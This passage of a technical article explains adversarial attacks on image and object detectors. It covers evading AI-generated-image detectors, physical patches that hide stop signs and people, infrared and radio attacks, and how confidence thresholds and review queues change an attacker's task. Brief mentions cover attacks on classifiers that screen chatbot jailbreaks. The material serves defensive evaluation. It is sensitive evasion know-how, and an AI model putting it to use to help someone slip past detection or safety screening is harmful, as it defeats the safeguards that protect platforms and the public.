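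Attacks also succeed more often than average when the surrogate resembles the target. With AutoAttack, sharing the target's exact architecture raised the success rate by 22 percentage points, and sharing its pretraining raised it by 9. With the other attack, sharing pretraining raised it by 21 points, sharing training data by 19 and sharing architecture by 13. Developers often start from a pretrained network that anyone can download, so an attacker may be able to start from the same one.

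These detectors were only moderately accurate. Mamede and colleagues report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image, so guessing gives 50%. (In the ten-image table in the first section, 22 of the 25 fake-real pairs are in the right order, which gives 88%.) The detectors averaged 93% on the kind of manipulation they were trained on, 75% on a mixture of manipulations, and 63% when the real faces also came from another dataset. A weak detector may have caught many of the fakes only narrowly before the attack, which would make them easier to hide. The researchers also trained each detector only once and tested no defended ones, so the exact percentages may not hold for a commercial product.

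### Learning from the target's answers

An attacker who can submit images to the target does not need a surrogate. If the service returns a score, the attacker can alter an image slightly, see how the score changes, and estimate the gradient from many trials. Testing one pixel at a time is slow. On the linear detector, it would take about 6,400 queries to find enough pixels to reach the threshold within a budget of 8/255. Each one-pixel change would also move the score by only about 0.00003, so rounding scores to two decimal places would hide the effect. Practical attacks therefore test patterns that change many pixels at once.

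A service that returns only a label reveals less than one that also returns scores. The attacker can start with a heavily altered image that already passes and move it step by step towards the original, checking each time that it still passes. Because each answer is only a yes or a no, this generally takes more queries than an attack that uses scores.

*Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) compares transfer attacks with query-based attacks on four published detectors of AI-generated images. The tests used 1,500 images, half of them real, and again a budget of 8/255. The detectors' average AUROC was 87.5% on clean images. An attack that used scores from up to 500 queries per image reduced this to 73.8% according to the paper's results table, but its text gives 64.9%. Mavali and colleagues attribute the modest effect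 to the small number of queries.

Transferring attacks from a single surrogate reduced the average to 48.8%, but the result depended heavily on the pairing of surrogate and target. One target, UnivFD, uses CLIP, a large pretrained model that relates images to text. Its AUROC fell from 91.4% to 18.0% when the surrogate also used CLIP, but only to 80.5% when the surrogate used a different kind of network.

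Attacks that used an ensemble of the three detectors other than the target were far more effective. They made the detectors useless by any of the paper's figures, although its table and text differ. For the plain ensemble attack, the average AUROC is 0.1% in the table but 14.0% in the text. For a version that randomly resizes the image at each step, it is 0.0% in the table and 2.0% in the text.

An AUROC below 50% means that the detector tends to give real images a higher score for being synthetic than it gives synthetic ones. The AUROC can fall this low because Mavali and colleagues also perturbed the real photographs to make them look synthetic. Their figures therefore combine the effects of forging images and discrediting genuine photographs, and a forger alone would lower the AUROC less.

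### Compression and a commercial service

Social media platforms shrink and compress uploaded images, which could erase a faint perturbation. Mavali and colleagues simulated this by reducing images to 75% of their size and applying fairly strong JPEG compression. This processing weakened the attacks. The average AUROC recovered to 16.4% under the plain ensemble attack, but only to 1.5% under the version with random resizing, presumably because that perturbation had already been computed to survive resizing.

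A harsher treatment, with blurring, stronger compression and added noise, raised the AUROC under the resizing attack to 28.2% but lowered it on unperturbed images from 87.5% to 66.6%. An operator who degraded every upload to remove perturbations would lose much of the detector's accuracy on ordinary images and still be open to attack.

Mavali and colleagues then tried the resizing attack on HIVE, a commercial detector they could access only through its public web page. They computed the perturbations on all four research detectors and submitted 200 images.

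| HIVE's performance | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 98.9% | 86.8% | 76.6% |
| Accuracy | 95.5% | 79.5% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic images caught, with 5% false alarms | 99% | 62% | 30% |

HIVE's developers confirmed the results. The service withstood the attack much better than the research detectors did, but an operator who accepted false alarms on at most 5% of real images would have missed most of the synthetic ones. That row again assumes that someone has perturbed the real images too. *RAID* (2025), which introduces a public set of perturbed images for testing such detectors, also reports that transferred perturbations evade commercial services such as Sightengine.

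A larger perturbation did not always help the forger. On one of the two image collections, at HIVE's recommended threshold of 0.9, the service caught 72% of synthetic images with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 82% with 8/255. The share of real photographs it classified correctly fell from 82% to 69%. Mavali and colleagues suggest that the stronger perturbation itself looked like a trace of image generation. But if half of that collection's 100 images were synthetic, the rise in detected synthetic images amounts to five images.

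### The stop-sign dispute

Designers of physical attacks optimise over many simulated views by a method called expectation over transformation:

minimise the average over T of L(T(x + δ))

Here each T is one combination of angle, distance, lighting and so on, applied to the perturbed object x + δ. Suppose a detector gives a stop sign a logit of 2 at 10, 20 and 30 metres, and its detection threshold is 0. A pattern optimised only for the 10-metre view might lower these logits by 4, 1 and 0, which hides the sign only at 10 metres. A pattern optimised for all three views might lower each logit by 2.5, which is a smaller drop at 10 metres but hides the sign at all three distances.

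In July 2017 it was unclear whether such patterns existed for object detectors. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, reported that existing physical attacks did not disrupt detection from a moving camera. They thought a perturbation worked only at a narrow range of distances, so a car driving towards a sign would soon detect it correctly. They left open whether someone could build a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions, and wrote that if not, adversarial examples might have little practical importance.

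Another group had meanwhile printed stop signs that fooled a classifier in photographs taken from various positions. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a follow-up to the July paper, tested these signs on YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both detectors still found them. The group that made the signs had cropped each photograph to the sign before classifying it. A detector has to locate the sign itself, and the placement of its box varies slightly each time, which may disturb a carefully aligned pattern.

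Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who had co-written the July paper, reversed its conclusion in December 2017 in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and used frames from 12 of them to compute a single pattern that lowered the average stop-sign score. When they digitally inserted the pattern into other videos, it fooled Faster R-CNN and, unchanged, a version of YOLO. Printed patterns were less reliable. The researchers stuck three onto a real sign and drove past, and two of them fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, far more garish pattern worked better, though they suspected that a tree behind the sign may have helped by reducing the contrast.

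Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) obtained stronger results in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Their attack on YOLO v2 lowered the highest stop-sign probability in any of the model's 1,805 proposed boxes per image, averaged over photographs of real signs and simulated changes in position, size and perspective. A printed poster covering the whole sign hid it from YOLO v2 in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. Stickers covering part of the sign hid it in 85% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. Faster R-CNN, which the researchers had not used to compute the poster, missed the poster-covered sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

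So the July paper was wrong to suggest that physical attacks might never become a serious problem, but it had identified a real obstacle. Lu and colleagues could hide a sign from a detector in a single image with a tiny change, but a pattern that worked throughout the approach to a sign had to alter it conspicuously. The changes Eykholt and colleagues made to signs were also plainly visible, although they were meant to pass for graffiti or odd lighting, and the researchers tested them only up to about 9 metres.

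### From stop signs to people

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys and colleagues computed a patch that hid people from YOLO, even though people differ in build, posture and clothing while stop signs all look alike. The person held a printed copy of the patch in front of them. A survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), lists many later designs for shirts and other clothing. It also describes a digital patch by Liu and colleagues that can be placed anywhere in the picture, without touching the objects it hides, and that reduced YOLO's mean average precision from 65.7% to 0.02%.

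A flat patch works badly when the wearer turns away or the camera looks down from above. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed a pattern for a whole outfit. They computed it on three-dimensional models of people, seen from random directions and at several sizes, with lighting matched to the background. They counted an attack as successful if the detector, at a threshold of 0.5, produced no "person" box that overlapped the person more than slightly.

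On rendered images, the pattern computed on Faster R-CNN hid people from that detector 93% of the time. It also worked on detectors it was not computed on, with success rates of 96% on FCOS, 66% on YOLOv8, 56% on YOLOv9 and 40% on YOLOv3. When Yan and colleagues left out the training at different sizes, success on Faster R-CNN dropped to 59%, so much of the effect came from optimising over expected views. An older patch design, AdvYOLO, repeated over the same clothing, succeeded only 3% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 0.1% on YOLOv9.

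The choice of surrogate mattered here too. The same method applied to YOLOv8 produced a pattern that succeeded 67% of the time on YOLOv8 but only 14% on YOLOv9, even though the two models belong to the same family. Yan and colleagues also printed the pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone, but all the percentages above are for rendered people.

### Infrared light and radio signals

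Some attacks use near-infrared light, which people cannot see but many camera sensors detect. Car makers often omit the filter that would block this light because the filter makes the camera worse in the dark. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) shone an infrared pattern onto traffic signs. The signs looked normal to people, but the camera recorded the pattern, which could make the model miss a sign or classify it as a different one.

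They computed the patterns from a classifier's scores, without access to its parameters, and simulated changes in brightness, position and alignment. They report success rates of up to 100% under the best conditions, in tests that varied the lighting, distance and angle and included a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The equipment cost less than $50, but the attack works only if the camera has no infrared filter and the attacker can obtain scores from the target model or a similar one. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get these scores through a vehicle's debugging interface, which few passers-by could reach.

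Some drone detectors pick up the radio signal between a drone and its operator, turn it into a spectrogram (an image of its frequencies over time) and run an image detector such as YOLO or Faster R-CNN on that. In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) transmitted a second, computed signal alongside the drone's own. They limited its average power to a tenth of the drone's and optimised it to hide one drone model without affecting the detection of others.

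They first added the signal to recordings. Average precision for the target drone had been between 0.90 and 0.98 on five detectors. It fell to 0.08 or less when they computed the signal on the detector under attack, and to between 0.33 and 0.64 when they computed it only on other architectures. Random noise of the same power had almost no effect, as with images.

The researchers then broadcast the signal in an office, with the antenna 3, 5 and 7 metres from the drone. Without the attack, the detectors missed at most 10% of the target drone's signals. With it, they missed at least 99% in most tests and 71.5% in the least successful one. They missed no more than 18.3% of the other drones' signals. The researchers had computed the signal on surrogates of all five architectures, trained on separate recordings, so the attacker already knew which kinds of model to expect. The drones were switched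 on but idle, and stayed on one channel. A drone in flight, hundreds of metres away and changing channels, would be a much harder test.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

Attacks on research models far outnumber tests on finished products. An early exception, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system. It reported that printed signs consistently fooled a car's camera in real driving, though a result from one car doesn't establish how common the weakness is.

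Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent cars from brands that sell widely in the United States. They used three published methods for hiding signs, including the one that Eykholt and colleagues had extended, and computed patterns with each method on both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two cars could read stop signs and three could read speed-limit signs, which made 30 combinations of pattern, sign and car. The researchers did three drives for each combination.

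The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. Errors in reproducing the attacks are unlikely to explain the failures, because the team's versions came close to or exceeded the published success rates on research models. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car, and each worked on all three drives.

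The published transfer rates did not predict which attacks would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the method with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes. An operator therefore has to test a product to find out whether it is vulnerable.

Wang and colleagues found that the failures may occur because some cars keep a detected sign in memory. They showed a car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. Such a car needs to detect the sign only once during the approach, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it.

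If a car remembers a sign after detecting it once, an attacker has to hide the sign in every frame, so success rates per frame are misleading. The outdoor poster tested by Eykholt and colleagues hid a sign in 72.5% of frames. If frames were independent, the chance of hiding it in ten frames in a row would be only 4%. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real chance is higher, but it can still be far below 72.5%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published attacks this way, some fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that is not there, since one false detection is enough.

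But memory cannot be the whole explanation. The car that missed the stop sign was one of the three with a memory, and the one car without a memory resisted all six patterns tried on it. The test conditions may also have helped the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, which gave the camera about 22 seconds to detect the sign, compared with less than five at 25 mph.

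The same reasoning applies to a security camera. An intruder has to stay hidden in every frame if one detection raises the alarm, but in only one of every ten frames if the system waits for ten detections in a row to avoid false alarms. Attackers who know how a system uses memory can also plan for it. Some driving systems combine the current camera image with information from earlier ones. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that those earlier images can preserve evidence of an object that the attack has hidden in the current one. They then optimised the object's appearance over the whole sequence, which suppressed detection more effectively but required white-box access.

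## Choosing a confidence threshold, and what it stops

An operator can make a detector harder to evade without retraining it by changing its thresholds. Raising the rejection threshold, the minimum confidence the system needs to accept an answer, makes it harder for an attacker to hide something, provided that rejected inputs are properly checked. The attacker then has to lower the score until the system is confident in the wrong answer. Raising the detection threshold makes hiding easier, because the score doesn't have to fall as far to avoid detection.

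### The trade-off between hiding and creating

The linear detector from the earlier sections gives its synthetic image a logit of 2, and changing every pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the logit by 1. Suppose the logits of clean images are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −2 for real photographs and on 2 for synthetic images.

| Detection threshold | As a logit | Change per pixel to hide a typical synthetic image | Change per pixel to get a typical real photograph reported | False alarms | Missed synthetic images |
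|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.034 | 0.006 | 27% | 0.04% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.04% | 27% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 prevents an attacker with the common budget of 8/255, or 0.031, from getting the typical synthetic image past the detector, but it raises the false-alarm rate to 27%. If 1 in 100 uploads is synthetic, 10,000 uploads would produce about 2,670 false alarms and 100 correct reports at a threshold of 0.2, compared with 225 and 98 at 0.5.

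Raising the threshold to 0.8 nearly eliminates false alarms, but an attacker can then hide an image from the detector with a change of less than two brightness levels per pixel. The higher threshold also makes false objects harder to create, although attacks such as Daedalus may still succeed because they push the scores of false boxes towards 1.

In every row, the change needed to hide and the change needed to create add up to 0.04. Moving the threshold only changes how this total is split between the two attacks. To make both harder, a developer has to change the model by widening the gap between the two groups of logits or making the logits less sensitive to changes in the pixels. A neural network's sensitivity varies from image to image, so the trade-off is less exact, but a lower threshold still makes hiding harder and creating easier.

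*Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) suggests choosing the threshold to suit the detector's use. In its examples, a news-verification desk might tolerate more false alarms to miss fewer synthetic images, while a service that authenticates art needs very few because each one discredits a human artist.

### Reading the detection threshold off clean data

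To choose the threshold, an operator sets aside clean, labelled images not used in training and decides what false-alarm rate is tolerable. With 10,000 real photographs and a tolerable rate of 1%, the threshold is the 100th-highest score among them. For the linear detector, that is a logit of about 0.33, or a score of 0.58. The operator then measures what share of held-out synthetic images the detector misses at this threshold. The linear detector would miss 4.7%, and an attacker could hide a typical synthetic image by changing each pixel by 0.017.

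The number of photographs matters because only the highest-scoring ones determine the threshold. With 10,000 photographs, the actual false-alarm rate will probably be between 0.8% and 1.2%. With 200, the threshold depends on only the top two scores, and the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to almost 3%.

For an object detector, the operator should count false alarms per image, not per box. YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidate boxes per image, so a 1% false alarm rate per box would mean about 106 false boxes in each image. A simple way to set the threshold is to record the highest "person" score in each of a set of images that contain no people, then choose the threshold from those scores.

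### Setting the rejection threshold

When a detector gives one score per image and has a detection threshold of 0.5, its confidence is the score or one minus the score, whichever is larger. The operator collects the held-out images that the detector classifies correctly and chooses what share of them to accept, such as 99%. With 5,000 of these images, the confidence threshold is the 51st-lowest confidence, so the system rejects the 50 images below it.

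The next table applies this to the linear detector, with equal numbers of real and synthetic images. The last column assumes that a reviewer catches every synthetic image the system rejects, so an attack succeeds only if the detector labels the image real with confidence above the threshold.

| Acceptance rate | Rejection threshold | Clean mistakes rejected | Change per pixel to hide a typical synthetic image |
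|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | – | none | 0.020 |
| 99% | 0.54 | 32% | 0.022 |
| 95% | 0.63 | 75% | 0.025 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 90% | 0.028 |

Rejection works well against ordinary mistakes, because most of them lie close to the boundary. It is much less effective against an attacker who can keep moving an image further past the boundary. Even when the system rejects one in ten of its correct decisions, an attacker with a perturbation budget of 8/255 can still hide the typical synthetic image.

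### Checking calibration

A detector's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the images that score 0.8 should be synthetic. To check this, an operator can group held-out images into score bands and compare each band's average score with its share of synthetic images.

The linear detector fails this check. If real and synthetic images are equally common, an image that scores 0.8 is 256 times as likely to be synthetic as real, a probability of 99.6%. If only 1 in 100 images is synthetic, the same score gives a probability of 72%. Calibration therefore depends on how common synthetic images are as well as on the detector.

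Choosing a detection threshold from held-out data does not require calibrated scores, because which images the detector reports depends only on the order of their scores. Multiplying all of the linear detector's logits by 4 would calibrate it for equal numbers of real and synthetic images, but the logit threshold for 1% false alarms would also become four times as large. The detector would report the same images and an attacker would need the same pixel changes to evade it, so calibration by itself adds no robustness.

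Calibration does matter when people treat the score as a probability. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, point out that if confidence is calibrated, the accuracy of the accepted answers is at least as high as the rejection threshold, so with a threshold of 0.9, at least 90% of them should be correct. This guarantee is an average over data like those used for calibration, which do not normally include an attacker's images, and it does not determine how many inputs the system will accept. Pang and colleagues also note that when there are several classes, rescaling the logits can change which of two images has the higher confidence, so an operator who recalibrates such a model should set the rejection threshold again.

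### Rechecking when the data change

A threshold can stop working even if nobody attacks the detector. Thakur and colleagues trained five detectors to distinguish human art from images made by two older generators. For each detector, they tried 99 thresholds on held-out data and chose the one that best balanced the two kinds of error. They then tested the detectors, with the same thresholds, on 10,000 images from a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

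The best detector, which used CLIP, missed 0.3% of synthetic images from familiar generators. It missed 43% of those from new generators, and the other four detectors missed between 44% and 58%. The CLIP detector's false-alarm rate stayed at or below 0.3%, so an operator who monitored only complaints about false alarms would not have noticed the increase in missed images.

The CLIP detector still had an AUROC of 96.6% on the new test, so it usually ranked synthetic images above human art, but many synthetic images now scored below the old threshold. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) correct this kind of error by shifting all of a detector's logits by a constant, which is equivalent to moving its threshold. They choose the shift that minimises the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates on about 100 images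 of the new kind. Without labels, they look for a dividing point between two clusters of logits.

On a benchmark of eight generators, this raised the average accuracy of one detector, RINE, from 81.8% to 97.9% with labels and 97.6% without. The method fails when the detector's scores no longer separate real images from synthetic ones. When CNNSpot, an older detector, was tested on images from the generator VQDM, accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 51.2% with labels and fell to 40.1% without.

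This method gives both kinds of error equal weight, so it needs to be modified for an operator with a strict limit on false alarms. The version without labels is also risky if it uses live uploads, because an attacker can influence the threshold by submitting many images.

Changes in harmless inputs can raise the false-alarm rate too. If a new phone camera moved the average logit of real photographs from −2 to −1.5, the linear detector's false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.5 would rise from 2.3% to 6.7%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) describes the same problem in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot break its rules. A threshold set on a curated collection of harmless prompts may produce a very different false-alarm rate on messages from real users. Operators should keep a small labelled sample of recent inputs and check both error rates whenever a new generator, camera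 or compression format becomes common.

### Attacks that stop just across the boundary

DeepFool is another attack that searches for the smallest successful change. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the predicted class changes. An attack that stops there leaves the two leading classes almost tied. On the linear detector, the smallest successful change leaves the confidence at about 0.5, so any rejection threshold in the table above would catch it.

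Blur, fog and sensor noise can also lower confidence, because they weaken the patterns the network relies on without pushing it towards a particular wrong answer. Pang and colleagues tested rejection on a version of CIFAR-10 with ten kinds of corruption, using thresholds that accepted 95% of correctly classified images. One network, trained to be less confident on perturbed images, was right on 92% of the JPEG-compressed images it accepted and 83% of the accepted images blurred as if by frosted glass. It was right on only 56% of the accepted images with reduced contrast, so many wrong answers still passed the threshold. The results don't include accuracy without rejection, so they don't show how much the threshold helped.

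Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, combined a confidence rule with an attack detector that looks for unusual patterns of activity inside the network. Their rule divides the second-highest class probability by the highest and rejects the image if the ratio is too large. For example, if the network assigns 60% to dog and 15% to cat, the ratio is 0.25. On CIFAR-10, they set the limit at 0.25 and rejected 7.2% of clean images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they set it at 0.5 and rejected 11.0%.

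They tested the system with attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the attack detector, but not the confidence rule. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the classifier got wrong and the system failed to reject.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, attack detector only | CIFAR-10, with confidence rule | ImageNet, attack detector only | ImageNet, with confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
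| L0 | 19.7% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 23.2% |
| L2 | 18.7% | 7.3% | 26.4% | 15.1% |
| Fast gradient sign | 6.9% | 3.4% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| DeepFool | 22.0% | 8.3% | 45.3% | 2.3% |

The confidence rule had by far its largest effect against DeepFool on ImageNet, where it rejected 95.5% of the attacked images. ImageNet has so many classes that another class is usually close by, and DeepFool stops as soon as it reaches one.

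Lu and colleagues argue that the two checks support each other, because raising the classifier's confidence in a wrong answer tends to make the activity inside the network more unusual. Their comparison shows that this depends on the attack detector. With an earlier detector that was easier to fool, the L2 attack on CIFAR-10 produced wrong answers with an average confidence of 96.7%, higher than the 95.5% for clean images. The confidence rule rejected 5.5% of the attacked images, a lower rate than for clean ones.

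### Making networks disagree

Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, lowered the confidence of wrong answers by combining many networks. They had noticed that attacks usually push images of a given class into only a few others. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, and for every class they trained one network on the classes it was most often mistaken for and another on the rest. They also trained one network on all ten classes, for a total of 21 networks for each dataset.

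Each class is in the training sets of 11 of these networks. If all 11 vote for that class, the system averages only their outputs, so the confidence can be high. Otherwise, it averages the outputs of all 21. A class with 10 of its 11 possible votes can then reach a confidence of only about 0.5, because those 10 networks add at most 1 each to the sum, the eleventh adds less than 0.5, and the others add almost nothing. With a threshold of 0.5, the system therefore rejects nearly every input on which the relevant networks disagree.

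Abbasi and Gagné tested this with the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool and the attack of Szegedy and colleagues. Most of the resulting misclassifications had a confidence below 0.5, and the system rejected far more of them at that threshold than a single network or five ordinary networks did. It also rejected some clean images that a single network classified correctly, especially on CIFAR-10. The researchers computed all the perturbations on a separate network, so the results cover only transfer attacks. An attacker with access to the ensemble could look for a perturbation that wins all 11 votes.

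### Attacks that keep going

Projected gradient descent continues past the boundary, and the further steps usually raise the network's confidence in the wrong answer. Pang and colleagues applied ten steps of it to two CIFAR-10 networks, again with an acceptance rate of 95%. An ordinary network correctly classified 0.22% of the attacked images without rejection and 0.18% of those it accepted, so the threshold did not help. On clean images, the same threshold raised accuracy from 95.4% to 98.4%.

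The other network was adversarially trained, which makes its confidence harder to manipulate. Its accuracy under attack was 53.6% on all images and 57.2% on the accepted ones. Pang and colleagues also trained an extra output to estimate the probability that the network assigns to the true class, and rejected images based on that estimate instead of ordinary confidence. Under a stronger attack with 100 steps and ten restarts, this raised accuracy on the accepted images only from 57.3% to 58.2%.

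Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) measured confidence differently in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*. They trained additional classifiers on the outputs of three of the network's layers and combined their scores. These classifiers give lower scores to images far from the training examples, so an unusual image should get a low score for every class. The researchers set the threshold to reject 10% of clean images from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

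Unlike the attacks in the two 2017 studies, theirs took account of the rejection rule and looked for a wrong class with the highest possible score. The defence still helped against small perturbations, because the attacked images were far from the training examples of any class and the system rejected more of them as the perturbation grew. Larger perturbations made the images resemble training examples of the wrong class, so the system accepted them. Using several layers gave somewhat better accuracy under attack than using only the last one.

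Sotgiu and colleagues count a rejection as an error on clean images but as a success on attacked ones. By that measure, a system that rejected everything would score 100% under attack. The accuracy of a system that can reject inputs therefore means little without its rejection rate on clean images.

### What happens to a rejected input

Rejection protects a system only if someone or something examines the rejected inputs. For example, the linear detector can be used with a detection threshold of 0.5 and a rejection threshold of 0.7. If a reviewer catches every synthetic image that the system rejects, an attacker has to change each pixel by 0.028 to get a typical one through. If the platform publishes rejected images without checking them, the attacker only has to lower the score to just under 0.7, which takes a change of 0.012 per pixel. Without a rejection rule, the attacker would have to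 change each pixel by 0.020, so publishing rejected images unchecked makes the system easier to evade than having no rejection rule.

Blocking every rejected image creates the opposite problem. To suppress a genuine photograph, an attacker only has to lower the detector's confidence below the threshold, which again takes a change of 0.012, rather than get the photograph classified as synthetic.

Object detectors discard every box below the detection threshold, so they can in effect let doubtful cases through without anyone having decided that they should. An operator can instead report boxes that score at least 0.5 and send those between 0.2 and 0.5 to a reviewer. To hide the pedestrian in the street-camera example, the attacker then has to get all three boxes below 0.2, which means lowering their logits by a total of 8.7, compared with 4.6 under the single threshold.

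Reviewers also have to be able to see what the detector missed. A person can spot a pedestrian behind a faint perturbation, but recognizing that a portrait is synthetic is much harder. Thakur and colleagues cite studies in which people misclassified a large share of real and generated images, and expert artists tended to label unusual human art as AI-generated. For such images, a second detector of a different kind or information about where the file came from may be more useful than having a person look at the picture.

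An attacker can also flood the review queue. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 images a day, sends 1% of them to review and has enough staff to review 1,500. An attacker who submits 5,000 images with scores near 0.5 would leave a backlog of about 4,500. If the platform publishes images that have waited too long, the attacker can get synthetic images through without making the detector confident about any of them. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested a similar attack on AI systems that screen requests to chatbots, and found that an added sentence could roughly double the number of harmless requests that some systems failed to pass, but hardly affected others.

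Attackers can also exploit systems that choose among several reviewers. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes perturbations that send an input to a less accurate expert, or to an accomplice paid for each case. Operators can reduce these risks by limiting how many doubtful images each account can submit, assigning reviewers independently of the image's content, and holding unreviewed images when the queue is full. Holding images delays legitimate users, so the platform also needs enough reviewers to handle surges.

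## How attackers get past a confidence threshold

An attacker who knows about a rejection threshold keeps perturbing the input past the decision boundary to make the model as confident as possible in a wrong answer. Suppose the operator of the linear detector sets the threshold at 0.85. To pass the typical synthetic image off as real, the attacker has to bring its score down to 0.15, a logit of −1.73. That takes a change of about 0.037 per pixel (nine or ten brightness levels), compared with 0.020 (five levels) without the threshold.

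A change of 0.037 slightly exceeds the common budget of 8/255, or 0.031, but the threshold also rejects 38% of the detector's correct decisions on clean images. Half of the synthetic images start with a logit below 2, and these are easier to hide than the typical synthetic image. The table shows the trade-off for an attacker with a budget of 8/255.

| Rejection threshold | Correct clean decisions accepted | Synthetic images an attacker can get accepted as real |
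|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 87% |
| 0.54 | 99% | 84% |
| 0.63 | 95% | 73% |
| 0.70 | 90% | 62% |
| 0.85 | 62% | 27% |
| 0.95 | 18% | 4% |

An attack that stops just across the boundary would get fewer than 2% of the synthetic images past any of these thresholds. Testing with that attack would therefore make even the 0.54 threshold look excellent, although a more persistent attacker can get 84% of the images past it.

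### Searching for the most confident error

With only two labels, lowering the confidence in the right one raises the confidence in the wrong one, so the attacker can use the same search and let it run longer. With more labels, the lost confidence may spread across several wrong ones, leaving none above the threshold. Suppose a network is 90% confident that a picture shows a dog. One perturbation lowers "dog" to 10% and leaves "cat" at 35%, "fox" at 30% and "wolf" at 25%. The answer is wrong, but a threshold of 50% rejects it. Another perturbation lowers "dog" only to 30% but raises "cat" to 65%, which passes. An attack that minimises the confidence in the true label would choose the first perturbation, even though the threshold rejects it.

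Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, therefore search for

maximise pₖ(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and all labels k ≠ y

where pₖ is the model's confidence in label k and y is the true label. The MaxConfidence attack of Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot has the same purpose, but it aims at one chosen label at a time. To find the most confident error, the attacker runs it for every wrong label and keeps the best result, which takes nine runs on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. The attack by Stutz and colleagues can switch labels during a single run.

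If a search finds the most confident wrong answer within the perturbation budget, the resulting attack passes every threshold that any other attack with that budget can pass. A defender can therefore use a single set of results to draw the whole trade-off curve between accepted clean images and successful attacks. On a linear detector, the gradient-sign perturbation always produces the most confident wrong answer. On a neural network, the search may miss it, so the measured success rate is a lower bound on the best attack's success rate.

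### The margin parameter κ

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* builds the demand for confidence into the loss function with the parameter κ:

f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ)

Here t is the label the attacker wants and Zᵢ is the logit of label i. Setting κ = 0 gives the loss described earlier. With κ = 5, the loss keeps falling until the logit of t is 5 higher than any other logit.

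With K labels, a lead of κ guarantees a confidence of at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^−κ). To be sure of passing a threshold of 0.99, an attacker needs a κ of about 4.6 with two labels, 6.8 with ten and 11.5 with a thousand. On the linear detector, a κ of about 1.73 is enough to pass the threshold of 0.85.

A larger κ also helps an attacker who computes a perturbation on a surrogate model, because it can still succeed if its margin is smaller on the target. The same paper recommends testing defences with high-confidence adversarial examples computed on an undefended model. It applied this test to defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the scores of a first.

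During distillation, the developer divides the logits by a constant, such as 100, then removes the division when the network goes into use. In the paper's experiment, this raised the average total magnitude of the logits from 5.8 to 482. The scores were then so close to 0 or 1 that the computer often rounded them to exactly those values. This made the gradient of the score zero and stalled earlier attacks, whose reported success rate had fallen from 95% to 0.5%. An attack on the logits succeeded every time, with perturbations on CIFAR-10 averaging 0.60 in L2 length, versus 0.33 on an ordinary network. A rejection threshold would not help such a network much, because its scores for wrong answers also round to 1 soon after an image crosses the boundary.

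### Why confident errors cost so little

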